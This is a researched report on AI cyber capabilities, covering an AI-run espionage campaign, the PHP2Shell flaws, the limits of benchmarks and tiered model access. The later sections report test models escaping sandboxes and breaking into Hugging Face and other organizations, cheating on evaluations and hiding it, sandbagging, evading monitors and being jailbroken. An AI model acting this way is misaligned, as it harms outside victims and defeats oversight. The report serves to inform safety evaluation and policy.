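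An AI developer can examine what users ask its models to do and what the models do in response, so it can establish that an attacker used its model and for which steps. It cannot see attacks that used another company's model or an open model run on the attacker's own computers. It may never learn what happened to the victims, and it decides which cases to publish.

Security companies and government agencies learn about attacks by investigating break-ins and running honeypots, decoy servers meant to attract attackers. This lets them count attempts, but the traffic seldom shows whether a person or a model wrote the exploit, and many attempts fail. In October 2026, the security company watchTowr reported attempts to exploit two PHP flaws, but it did not identify the attackers or establish how many organizations they had compromised (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities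 Exploitation*).

Google's yearly totals of exploited zero-days show no clear rise between 2023 and 2025. But the totals leave out undetected attacks and do not show how attackers found the flaws. They also predate Claude Mythos Preview, so they cannot show the effect of the strongest models.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

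People chose the targets, built the harness and got the model to take part despite its training to refuse. They also decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. The model did most of the work between these decisions. It mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested exploit code, and sorted the stolen data. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

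Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It based this estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, so the figure measures the amount of activity, not how much each task mattered. For example, choosing a target takes a person minutes, but it determines who gets attacked.

The company writes that the model discovered vulnerabilities in its targets, but never mentions zero-days. Finding a weakness in one bank's systems is a different task from finding an unknown flaw in a product that thousands of organizations use. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, and most of their own development work went into connecting these tools to the model.

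The campaign therefore resembles a cyber range more than an exploit benchmark. Even Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months later, did poorly on *ExploitGym*, so the model used in the campaign would probably have scored close to zero. A government relying only on such scores would have underestimated what attackers could already do.

The model also slowed the attackers down by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work and by presenting public information as important discoveries. In a capture-the-flag task, an automatic check would reject such claims at once, but the attackers had to check the results themselves.

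The evidence that the attackers used Claude is strong, because it comes from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic also attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence" (quoted in SecureWorld's *Anthropic*, 2025), but that attribution is harder to judge because the company's report does not set out the evidence for it.

Anthropic has since reported many more cases. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware, links Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report to 37 of the company's labels for tracked actors, and the espionage report to one. The later report covers AI misuse in general, so the 37 may not all be hacking groups.

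### Two flaws in PHP

The PHP case of October 2026 did involve new flaws, and researchers using AI were the first to find a way to exploit them. The PHP programming language runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) summarizes the account of the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language. An outside security audit drew attention to one of the two flaws in 2024, but nobody knew how to use it to run code on a server, and the possible fixes risked breaking existing software or creating new problems. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

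On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws, and fixing them became the foundation's top security priority. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them during audits. According to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026), Calif was working through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cyber models.

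OpenAI says that frontier AI found the problem, two flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell, before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). For the older flaw, though, AI seems to have contributed mainly to exploitation. Tredger (2026), in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*, quotes the BBC's cyber correspondent, Joe Tidy, as saying that researchers had suspected the flaw in 2024 but could not work out an attack until AI helped. The model's share of the work is hard to separate from that of Calif's specialists. Calif also credited another researcher with first discovering the vulnerability and developing an exploit.

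The foundation and its partners kept the flaws secret for about ten weeks while they prepared fixes and distributed them to the largest web hosts. Rumours appeared on social media on 19 October. A forum user later admitted to breaking the embargo by accident, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and the video kept circulating after the firm deleted it.

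The foundation brought its announcement forward by a day, to 21 October. Early that morning Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the patch in advance, released it to its customers. Attackers could then study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of exploitation justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not withstand scrutiny.

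Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, and Japanese banks and airlines suspended some services. About 5.1 million internet addresses appeared to be running PHP, and at least 758,000 of them (15 percent) used versions that no longer received updates. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

### Attempts, working exploits and break-ins

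Attackers started before the fixes came out. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that Amazon saw the first attempts on 17 October, two days before the rumours and four days before the announcement. Someone outside the trusted companies therefore probably knew about the flaws while they were still zero-days. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, suggests that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently. The timing does not show which, or whether those attackers used AI.

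Cloudflare's chief executive said the company saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and millions by the following day (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Yet officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen one succeed. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, said his staff had expected attackers to move much faster.

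Some specialists did have working exploits. A researcher at the security startup Tolmo said his team built one in less than a day. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Trail of Bits also had one, which its chief executive described as reliable against ordinary servers under normal load. The company did not release it.

By 26 October, honeypots (decoy servers) run by a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 exploitation requests from over 600 addresses. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful takeovers of his own decoy servers. He had configured them to be easy to exploit, so his result shows that attackers had a working exploit, but not that it worked on most websites. *ExploitGym* found a similar difference when researchers switched protections on.

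It was also hard to establish how attackers had entered a particular network. On 23 October, the research group Unit 42 linked an attack on a European government agency to the PHP flaws. It retracted the claim two days later because it could not confirm that the attackers had got in through either flaw.

On 28 October, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that China-linked hackers had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromising 24 firewalls and a network linked to the US government. OffSeq, a threat-monitoring service, also lists compromises of devices made by Palo Alto Networks. Attributing the attacks to China-linked hackers does not establish whether a model wrote their exploit, since by then they could also have worked from the published fix.

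There were far fewer of these break-ins than many people had feared. Whittaker, who had expected mass attacks, concluded on 30 October that the flaws were difficult to exploit and that early patching by the largest hosts had probably protected many servers. Krazit, writing on the day of the announcement, thought the disclosure process had failed at the crucial moment. Both judgements are reasonable, because the flaws became public early, but only after the largest hosts had received their patches.

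The absence of mass attacks is therefore weak evidence about what attackers can do with AI. They may have lacked the skill, or they may have had a working exploit but found that the most valuable targets had already installed the fix. The danger also continued after October. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a related flaw on 23 November. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

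### How quickly attacks follow disclosure

In several cases from 2026, attackers moved faster than the delay of days that Britain's NCSC had described a year earlier.

| Software | Date of disclosure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Magento, used for online shops | 23 March 2026 | Attackers exploited the flaw within hours |
| WordPress, used to run websites | 17 July 2026 | Public exploit tools appeared within hours, and scanning began immediately |
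| PHP | 21 October 2026 | Attempts had begun four days earlier and reached the millions within a day |

MacDonald's *Magento PolyShell* describes the Magento case, and Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* describes the WordPress case. Three well-known emergencies do not establish a trend, because flaws that attackers ignore for months get much less attention. Fast exploitation is also poor evidence of AI use. Attackers began exploiting Log4Shell, a flaw in a common Java component, within hours of its disclosure in December 2021, when language models could not do this kind of work.

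Any average delay would depend on which event marks the end of the delay. For PHP, the delay was minus four days when measured to the first attempt, and about five days when measured to the first widely reported success against decoys. When measured to the report of compromised firewalls, it was a week. A study that counts attempts will make attackers look much faster than one that counts break-ins, so comparing the two cannot show that AI has sped attackers up.

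### Whether attackers need new flaws

Many attackers may have little use for a model that can find zero-days. Sanabria (2026), a security writer, argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that most criminals want easy money and can still get it by exploiting flaws that are several years old. He accepts that attackers use AI to improve fraudulent messages, copy websites and carry out parts of some attacks. But as of September 2026, he had seen little evidence that using AI to create zero-days was becoming normal, and he had seen no increase in zero-day use.

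This is one practitioner's judgement, and he invites readers to correct him. Google's totals up to 2025 are consistent with it, as is the espionage campaign, in which a well-funded group with valuable targets still used mostly ordinary tools. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited almost none of the catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, which also fits his judgement, though many of those flaws were recent.

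His argument also explains how a model's test scores can rise steeply without a matching rise in attacks. An attacker who can get into the print-shop chain through a flaw it should have patched in 2022 gains nothing from a model that can find a new one. If the chain and others like it started patching promptly, the attacker would have a reason to pay for new flaws.

Sanabria suspects that cost also holds attackers back, and suggests that even tens of thousands of dollars might discourage them. GPT-5.5's exploits on *ExploitGym* and GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy typically cost less than $300 each, but evaluators had switched off the models' safeguards. An attacker would have to get past those safeguards or use a weaker open model, and would also have to find a suitable target.

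The NCSC's warning that AI will speed up exploitation is compatible with most of this, because it concerns flaws that are already public. A model that turns a new patch into an exploit within hours would give attackers who never use zero-days more flaws to choose from, and would leave organizations that take weeks to install updates exposed for longer. *ExploitGym* and *ExploitBench* start from known flaws, so they are more relevant to these attackers than searches for unknown flaws are.

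Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it can carry out a whole attack. He describes a benchmark from the consulting firm Booz Allen in which models try to take over a simulated company network. Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra succeeded reliably, and three other models, including the open-weight GLM-5.2, succeeded occasionally. If attackers move to open-weight models, AI developers will have no records of what the attackers do, and it will become harder to tell how much of an attack a model carried out.

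## Why a test score can be too high or too low

Governments will depend more on test scores when there are fewer records of real attacks. A score can underestimate a model's ability, for example because the model refused the task or ran out of time. It can also overestimate that ability, for example because the model found the answer online.

### Refusals and early stops

Developers guard against misuse with filters that check requests and answers, and with training that teaches the model to refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic switched off their filters for the main *ExploitGym* runs, but the effects of the training remained. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the 898 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23.

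These refusals probably made little difference. GPT-5.4 solved 54 of the 862 tasks it did not refuse, or 6.3 percent. At the same rate, it would have solved about two of the 36 it refused.

Filters affect the score much more. When the researchers switched OpenAI's standard filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped the model in 88.2 percent of cases before it used any tools. In the rest, it made a few requests but no progress towards an exploit. The same model solved 120 tasks with the filters off, so a test of the public version alone would have suggested that it could not write exploits. The researchers used their ordinary instructions and did not try to evade the filters, so the result doesn't show how well the filters would stop a determined attacker.

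Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15, and refusals do not seem to explain the difference. The transcripts show that Opus 4.7 often gave up early after deciding that the flaw was not exploitable. It spent an average of 14 minutes and $3.40 on each task, compared with 67 minutes and $21.76 for Opus 4.6. The researchers also ran Opus 4.7 at a lower effort setting, so the comparison is not quite fair.

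Some of those decisions to stop may have been correct, since not every flaw in the set is exploitable. But the score reflects both Opus 4.7's skill and how long it kept working, so it is weak evidence that the newer model is less capable.

### Budgets, tools and elicitation

Good elicitation means giving a model clear instructions, suitable tools, enough time and money, and more than one attempt. Changing these conditions can affect a score as much as using a new model. A different harness had this effect on *CyberGym*, as did lifting the spending limit on *CyberGym-E2E*.

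*ExploitGym* probably understates the best models' abilities for similar reasons. Wang and colleagues report that the two leading models ran out of time on 24 to 36 percent of tasks. The agents had no specialised tools for analysing flaws, and almost all of them worked from the same instructions, which may have suited some models better than others.

One way to check elicitation is to raise the budget and see whether the model's score keeps improving. Mythos Preview's score improved when it had six hours per *ExploitGym* task instead of two, so its two-hour score is best read as a minimum. Opus 4.6's score barely improved, although a better harness might still have raised it.

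A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In experiments that the safety lab Apollo Research published in December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on arithmetic questions after reading that a high score would lead to the removal of its arithmetic skills. Wang and colleagues report no such case in *ExploitGym*. But sandbagging could not be detected from the score alone, because a model that pretends a flaw is unexploitable gets the same zero as one that believes it is. Evaluators have to read the transcripts, which may not include the model's real reason for stopping.

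### Answers the model can find or remember

Many cyber benchmarks reuse competition puzzles or old flaws, and the solutions are often public. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, identified three cases in which GPT-5 found Cybench answers or walkthroughs online, one case for OpenAI's o3 and none for the other models examined. Scale AI, another evaluator, had already caught models using search tools to look up benchmark answers.

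Evaluators can prevent a model from searching for solutions online by cutting off its internet access, but the model may still reproduce a solution from its training data. This is harder to detect because a transcript shows searches, but not whether a solution came from training.

Newer flaws reduce this problem. GPT-5.4 exploited a browser flaw that Google's fuzzing service reported in October 2025, after the model's training data ends, so it could not have learned about that report in training. Most *ExploitGym* tasks have no widely available solution, but some of the Linux kernel tasks do, because they come from a Google programme with working exploits and detailed write-ups. Wang and colleagues have their AI judges reject attempts that reproduce a known public exploit, but a judge may not recognise one that the model has remembered and adapted. Some of the models' success on the kernel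 tasks could therefore come from memory.

### Scoring that a model can game

AISI defines cheating as a model taking an action outside the scope of its task, with or without intent to deceive. In July 2026, AISI found that every model it had checked for this behaviour attempted it without being prompted to. It checked five models, with 475 runs each, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain’s safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview.

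These are rates of attempted cheating, so an evaluator cannot correct a score by subtracting them. More capable models did not clearly cheat more often, and AISI thinks training methods strongly influence how often a model cheats. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they often did not mention it in their written reasoning, so evaluators have to check what a model did as well as what it wrote.

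Some benchmarks make cheating easy. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated tool that looks for ways to earn points without doing the work. The tool found 219 weaknesses in ten popular benchmarks for agents, which cover tasks such as programming and using websites. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a task. On four of the better-designed benchmarks, repeated repairs cut the share of tasks it could game from nearly all to less than 10 percent.

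None of the ten audited benchmarks is a cyber benchmark, so the audit does not show that cyber scores are inflated. But a model that is good at finding flaws in software may also be good at finding flaws in the software that scores it.

Different versions of a benchmark can also use different scoring rules. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's internal version of *ExploitGym* checked only whether the answer was correct, not whether the agent had used the intended flaw. Under that rule, GPT-5.5's published total would have been 210 instead of 120.

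The difference also affects estimates of how many tasks are solvable. OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer at least once on 700 of the 898 tasks by July, while Wang and colleagues' agents exploited the intended flaw on 239. Agents may have solved some of the 700 through other flaws or by cheating, so the higher figure does not mean that 700 of the intended flaws are exploitable.

### Help that an attacker would lack

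An attacker may have some of the help that *ExploitGym* gives its agents, particularly when exploiting an n-day in open-source software, but someone attacking a company's server seldom has all of it. The setup error on Zero Energy also gave the models help that an outside attacker would lack.

The browser flaw from October 2025 shows how much a result depends on the test conditions. The supplied input crashed only a special version of the browser engine that developers use for testing, and caused a harmless error in the ordinary version. GPT-5.4 still took control of the ordinary version, but Wang and colleagues had switched off several protections, and the model failed when they restored them. Its success is good evidence of skill, but not of a danger to people using a fully protected browser.

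### What repeated attempts change

A test with one attempt per task understates what an attacker could achieve by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 65 percent. Ten attempts would cost about $350 at GPT-5.5's average on *ExploitGym*.

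This calculation applies to a model that has a 10 percent chance of success on each flaw. A model that always succeeds on one flaw in ten and never on the others would also score 10 percent, but ten attempts at every flaw wouldn't raise its score. Evaluators can tell the two models apart only by repeating the tasks. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three attempts at the flaws it could exploit, which is closer to the second pattern.

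Attackers can also try many targets. With an independent 1 percent chance against each of 300 organizations, an attacker would have about a 95 percent chance of getting into at least one. Failed attempts against a live network may alert its defenders, who can then block the next one. An attacker who is still writing an exploit doesn't run this risk, because they can test it on a private copy of the software.

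### What a few runs can establish

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs, but its true success rate under those conditions could be below 100 percent. A model that succeeds 74 percent of the time would succeed in all 12 runs about once in every 40 sets of 12. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from about 74 to 100 percent.

The range is wider when a model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. One version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and another completed it in 6 of 10. The 95 percent intervals for their success rates are about 7 to 65 percent and 26 to 88 percent. These overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

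Chance affects scores less on large benchmarks. Mythos Preview's score of 17.5 percent on the 898 *ExploitGym* tasks has a margin of error of about 2.5 points in either direction. But a margin of error does not account for refusals, leaked answers or a short time limit, which can still make the score on a large benchmark too high or too low.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on *ExploitGym* left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026).

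An agent that steals an answer has not shown that it can exploit the flaw in its task, so any score it earns that way is invalid. But the break-in was also evidence of ability, which a government that saw only the benchmark score would have missed. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the skills its models had shown in simulated networks also apply in the real world.

Tasks that looked impossible contributed to the incident. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July, and the agents spent much of their activity on those. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up and that some took greater risks as they spent more effort. The benchmark's designers lack working exploits for some of the flaws, so nobody can promise an agent that its task has a solution.

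### Testing with the safeguards off

Testing a model's full ability requires turning off its filters, which removes a layer of protection before anyone knows how capable the model is. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) defends this practice by arguing that such tests are meant to measure the underlying model, but accepts that it is safe only if the test is properly contained.

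After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during *ExploitGym* tests. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and instructions that ChatGPT uses. Evaluators could use a similar setup, but it might change how the model approaches the task and so lower its score.

Monitoring avoids some of this trade-off because a monitor can watch a run without blocking the task. OpenAI already had AI monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it had not applied them to these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. AISI found that models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning, so these monitors might work less well in other cases.

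### Similar incidents elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and within two weeks both Anthropic and AISI had reported incidents.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed in 2026 | 21 July | 30 July | 4 August |
| Internet access during the test | Blocked, but the models got out | Left open by mistake | Allowed on purpose |
| Runs involved | Total not given in its public summary | 6 of the 141,006 reviewed | 10 of 122 |
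| How the organization found out | A security alert | A review of old transcripts | A security alert |
| Effect on outsiders | Break-in at Hugging Face | Break-ins at three organizations | No resulting real-world harm found |

Anthropic's six runs amount to about one in 23,500, but a rare failure can still matter when a company runs this many tests. The earliest of the six dated from April. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions.

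Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so at first they mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but persuaded itself that it was not. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees a possible improvement across the three models but warns that three isolated incidents cannot establish one.

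AISI's case is harder to explain by confusion about internet access, because the institute had deliberately allowed that access. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that they were affecting real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by the intended route, but agents also took out-of-scope actions in runs where they had the information they needed.

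One agent also left accounts and other material online that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, so ordinary confidence intervals would understate the uncertainty in any success rate calculated from them.

The incidents at AISI happened between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some observers thought it obvious by then that the models should not have had open internet access. AISI admits that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. It had allowed access because real attackers have it, and this reason still applies. AISI later kept the models offline on Zero Energy, which made the testing less realistic in this respect.

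### What developers and officials want to change

OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in every test or reinforcement-learning run that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company is also isolating its test environments more strictly and training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August.

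Some of these changes address human failures. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission, but the people leading the response in early July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must raise the alarm and who can stop a run.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it began reviewing transcripts. It wants test environments, including those that outside companies run, to meet the same security standards as any other system that runs its models. It also suggests telling a model exactly which systems it may attack. This takes little effort and might have prevented some of the intrusions. AISI had not told its agents to avoid real people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary before.

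AISI will now require a specific justification for internet access, monitor runs as they happen, and check that each task can be solved in the intended way. The last change should make tests safer and scores more accurate, because a score is too low when a model fails an impossible task and too high when it passes by cheating.

METR had already documented dozens of similar incidents across the major AI companies. It wants developers to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would prefer independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them.

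METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, published a 91-page outside review of the OpenAI incident, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the break-in at Hugging Face but not the warning signs in May or the agents' later activity on OpenAI's own network.

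In Britain, the incidents raised the question of whether testing before release should remain voluntary. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the current system in August but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Mandatory testing would give AISI access to models that a developer might otherwise withhold, but it would not make the tests safer to run, and AISI would need secure facilities for more of them.

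## Dual use: who gains, and who is given access

After testing a model, a developer has to decide whether to release it, to whom, and which requests to block. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set thresholds for cyber capability in advance, while Anthropic relies more on case-by-case judgement. All three now give only vetted customers access to their models' strongest hacking abilities.

### How companies turn results into decisions

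OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for cyber capability. A model reaches the lower level, High, if it removes a bottleneck that limits how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI does not release such a model until it judges that safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. The higher level, Critical, concerns zero-day exploits and new kinds of attack on hardened targets, and it requires safeguards during development as well. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides.

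OpenAI's models moved through these levels quickly. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores on capture-the-flag tasks rose from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The company then began planning as though every new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that by 7 August OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was Critical.

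OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the evidence that settled the matter. Astra scored 100 percent on *ExploitBench*, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the benchmark's flaws in training, so it built a private version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in the same browser engine. Astra exploited these flaws to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two zero-days in the process. In assessments led by specialists, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and wrote working exploits for them.

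The specialists' assessments matter most here, because benchmarks that start from known flaws cannot show that a model meets a definition about zero-days. But the definition refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system, so the company had to judge whether that was enough.

The Critical rating delayed Astra and made it more expensive to run. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

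OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. A Critical rating therefore does not prohibit release. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, ordinary users could have the model review code for security but not write exploits. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work, and its Daybreak programme for trusted defenders was to follow. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to, which weakens one of the safeguards the release depends on.

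Anthropic has no equivalent cyber level in its main safety policy. The policy's published change log, which runs to version 3.3 (May 2026), describes thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automating AI research, but none for hacking. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities, even though the policy did not require it to. The lack of a cyber threshold lets Anthropic act before a model meets a fixed definition, but outsiders have no published standard for checking its decisions.

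Google DeepMind bases its threshold on uplift, or how much a model helps people carry out attacks. Under the September 2025 version of its safety framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional harm. Such a model needs stronger protection for its weights and, before general release, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An earlier alert threshold gives the company time to prepare. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold in 2025, but not the cyber threshold. Uplift is closer to what a government wants to know than a benchmark score is, but it is harder to measure because few trials have compared people working with and without a model.

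Companies also keep separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own risk tiers for cyber offence, and Anthropic assesses its models under a Frontier Compliance Framework as well as its main policy. To find out what a company has promised about hacking, a reader has to check both kinds of document.

### One model, two versions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Both use the same underlying model and cost the same. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but customers must apply for access to Mythos.

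Fable's filters block exploit writing and penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission). An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that cyber blocks fell by about 60 percent from Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust.

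Both claims could be true if most of the earlier blocks were mistakes. But a filter that let more harmful requests through would also block fewer requests, so the fall in blocks is not evidence of robustness. To show robustness, Anthropic would need to compare the share of harmful requests that each version stops.

Because the two versions share a model, a successful jailbreak could give a Fable user some of the abilities reserved for Mythos. A jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted the US export controls of June 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new filter blocks that jailbreak technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The figure covers only that technique and is little evidence of how well the filter would block techniques nobody has reported.

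Approved customers get Mythos through one of three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it adds | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals, including open-source maintainers | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
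| Red Team Access | Organizations whose testers do offensive work | Authorized penetration testing and exploit writing | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organizations authorized to test systems such as power grids | Attack tests on critical infrastructure | 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Anthropic tested the access tiers on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated multi-stage attacks. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that the filters on the generally available model blocked every attempt at the first prompt. The filters blocked 46 of 50 attempts with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of 50 attempts, the same success rate as with no safeguards.

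On this test, the filters gave no protection against someone who had stolen a Red Team account, so Anthropic has to rely on controls around the account. It requires background checks and phishing-resistant logins, and it normally keeps records of use to look for abuse.

Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also have Mythos scan their code through a product called Claude Security, without joining the programme. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when a user can steer the model directly. A customer who receives only a list of findings and suggested patches cannot ask for an exploit. The findings are still sensitive, because each points to a flaw nobody has fixed yet.

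### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

The maker of a program can search each new version for flaws before anyone else can, with the source code and the people who wrote it at hand. Flaws fixed before release never reach users. One fix protects everyone who installs it, while an attacker has to find a way into each target. If makers remove flaws faster than programmers add them, attackers will eventually have few left to find.

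That argument depends on defenders having models at least as good as the attackers', using them first, and getting fixes installed. It also depends on a program containing a limited number of serious flaws.

The argument that attackers gain more is that a defender has to find every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only one. Fixes also spread slowly, and attackers can learn from each patch where the flaw was. This argument depends on defenders missing flaws that attackers can find, and on one flaw being enough for an attack. One flaw is less likely to be enough where mitigations force an attacker to combine several flaws or where a security team is watching.

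Suppose the print shop's picture program has 40 serious flaws, and its maker finds and fixes 36 of them. If an attacker has an independent 50 percent chance of finding each of the other four, the chance of finding at least one is about 94 percent (1 − 0.5⁴). If the chance for each flaw is only 2 percent, the chance of finding at least one is about 8 percent, even though the maker fixed the same 36 flaws.

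An attacker's chance depends largely on whether the attacker and the maker overlook the same flaws. An attacker using the same model as the maker will probably miss much of what the maker missed, but one with a better model will not. Recent evidence suggests that the difference between models matters. On Anthropic's test of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3 percent, about 150 fewer. Pogorelec also cites a security firm, unnamed by Anthropic, which found that one in six of Mythos's confirmed bugs had been missed by every other frontier model it tested.

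Mozilla's experience with Firefox partly supports each side. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, says each round of scanning with Claude has left fewer and subtler bugs. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, finding flaws in code where the older model had found none. A good test of whether flaws run out would be to scan one unchanged version of a program with each new model. If the number of new serious flaws fell towards zero, that would support the idea that they do.

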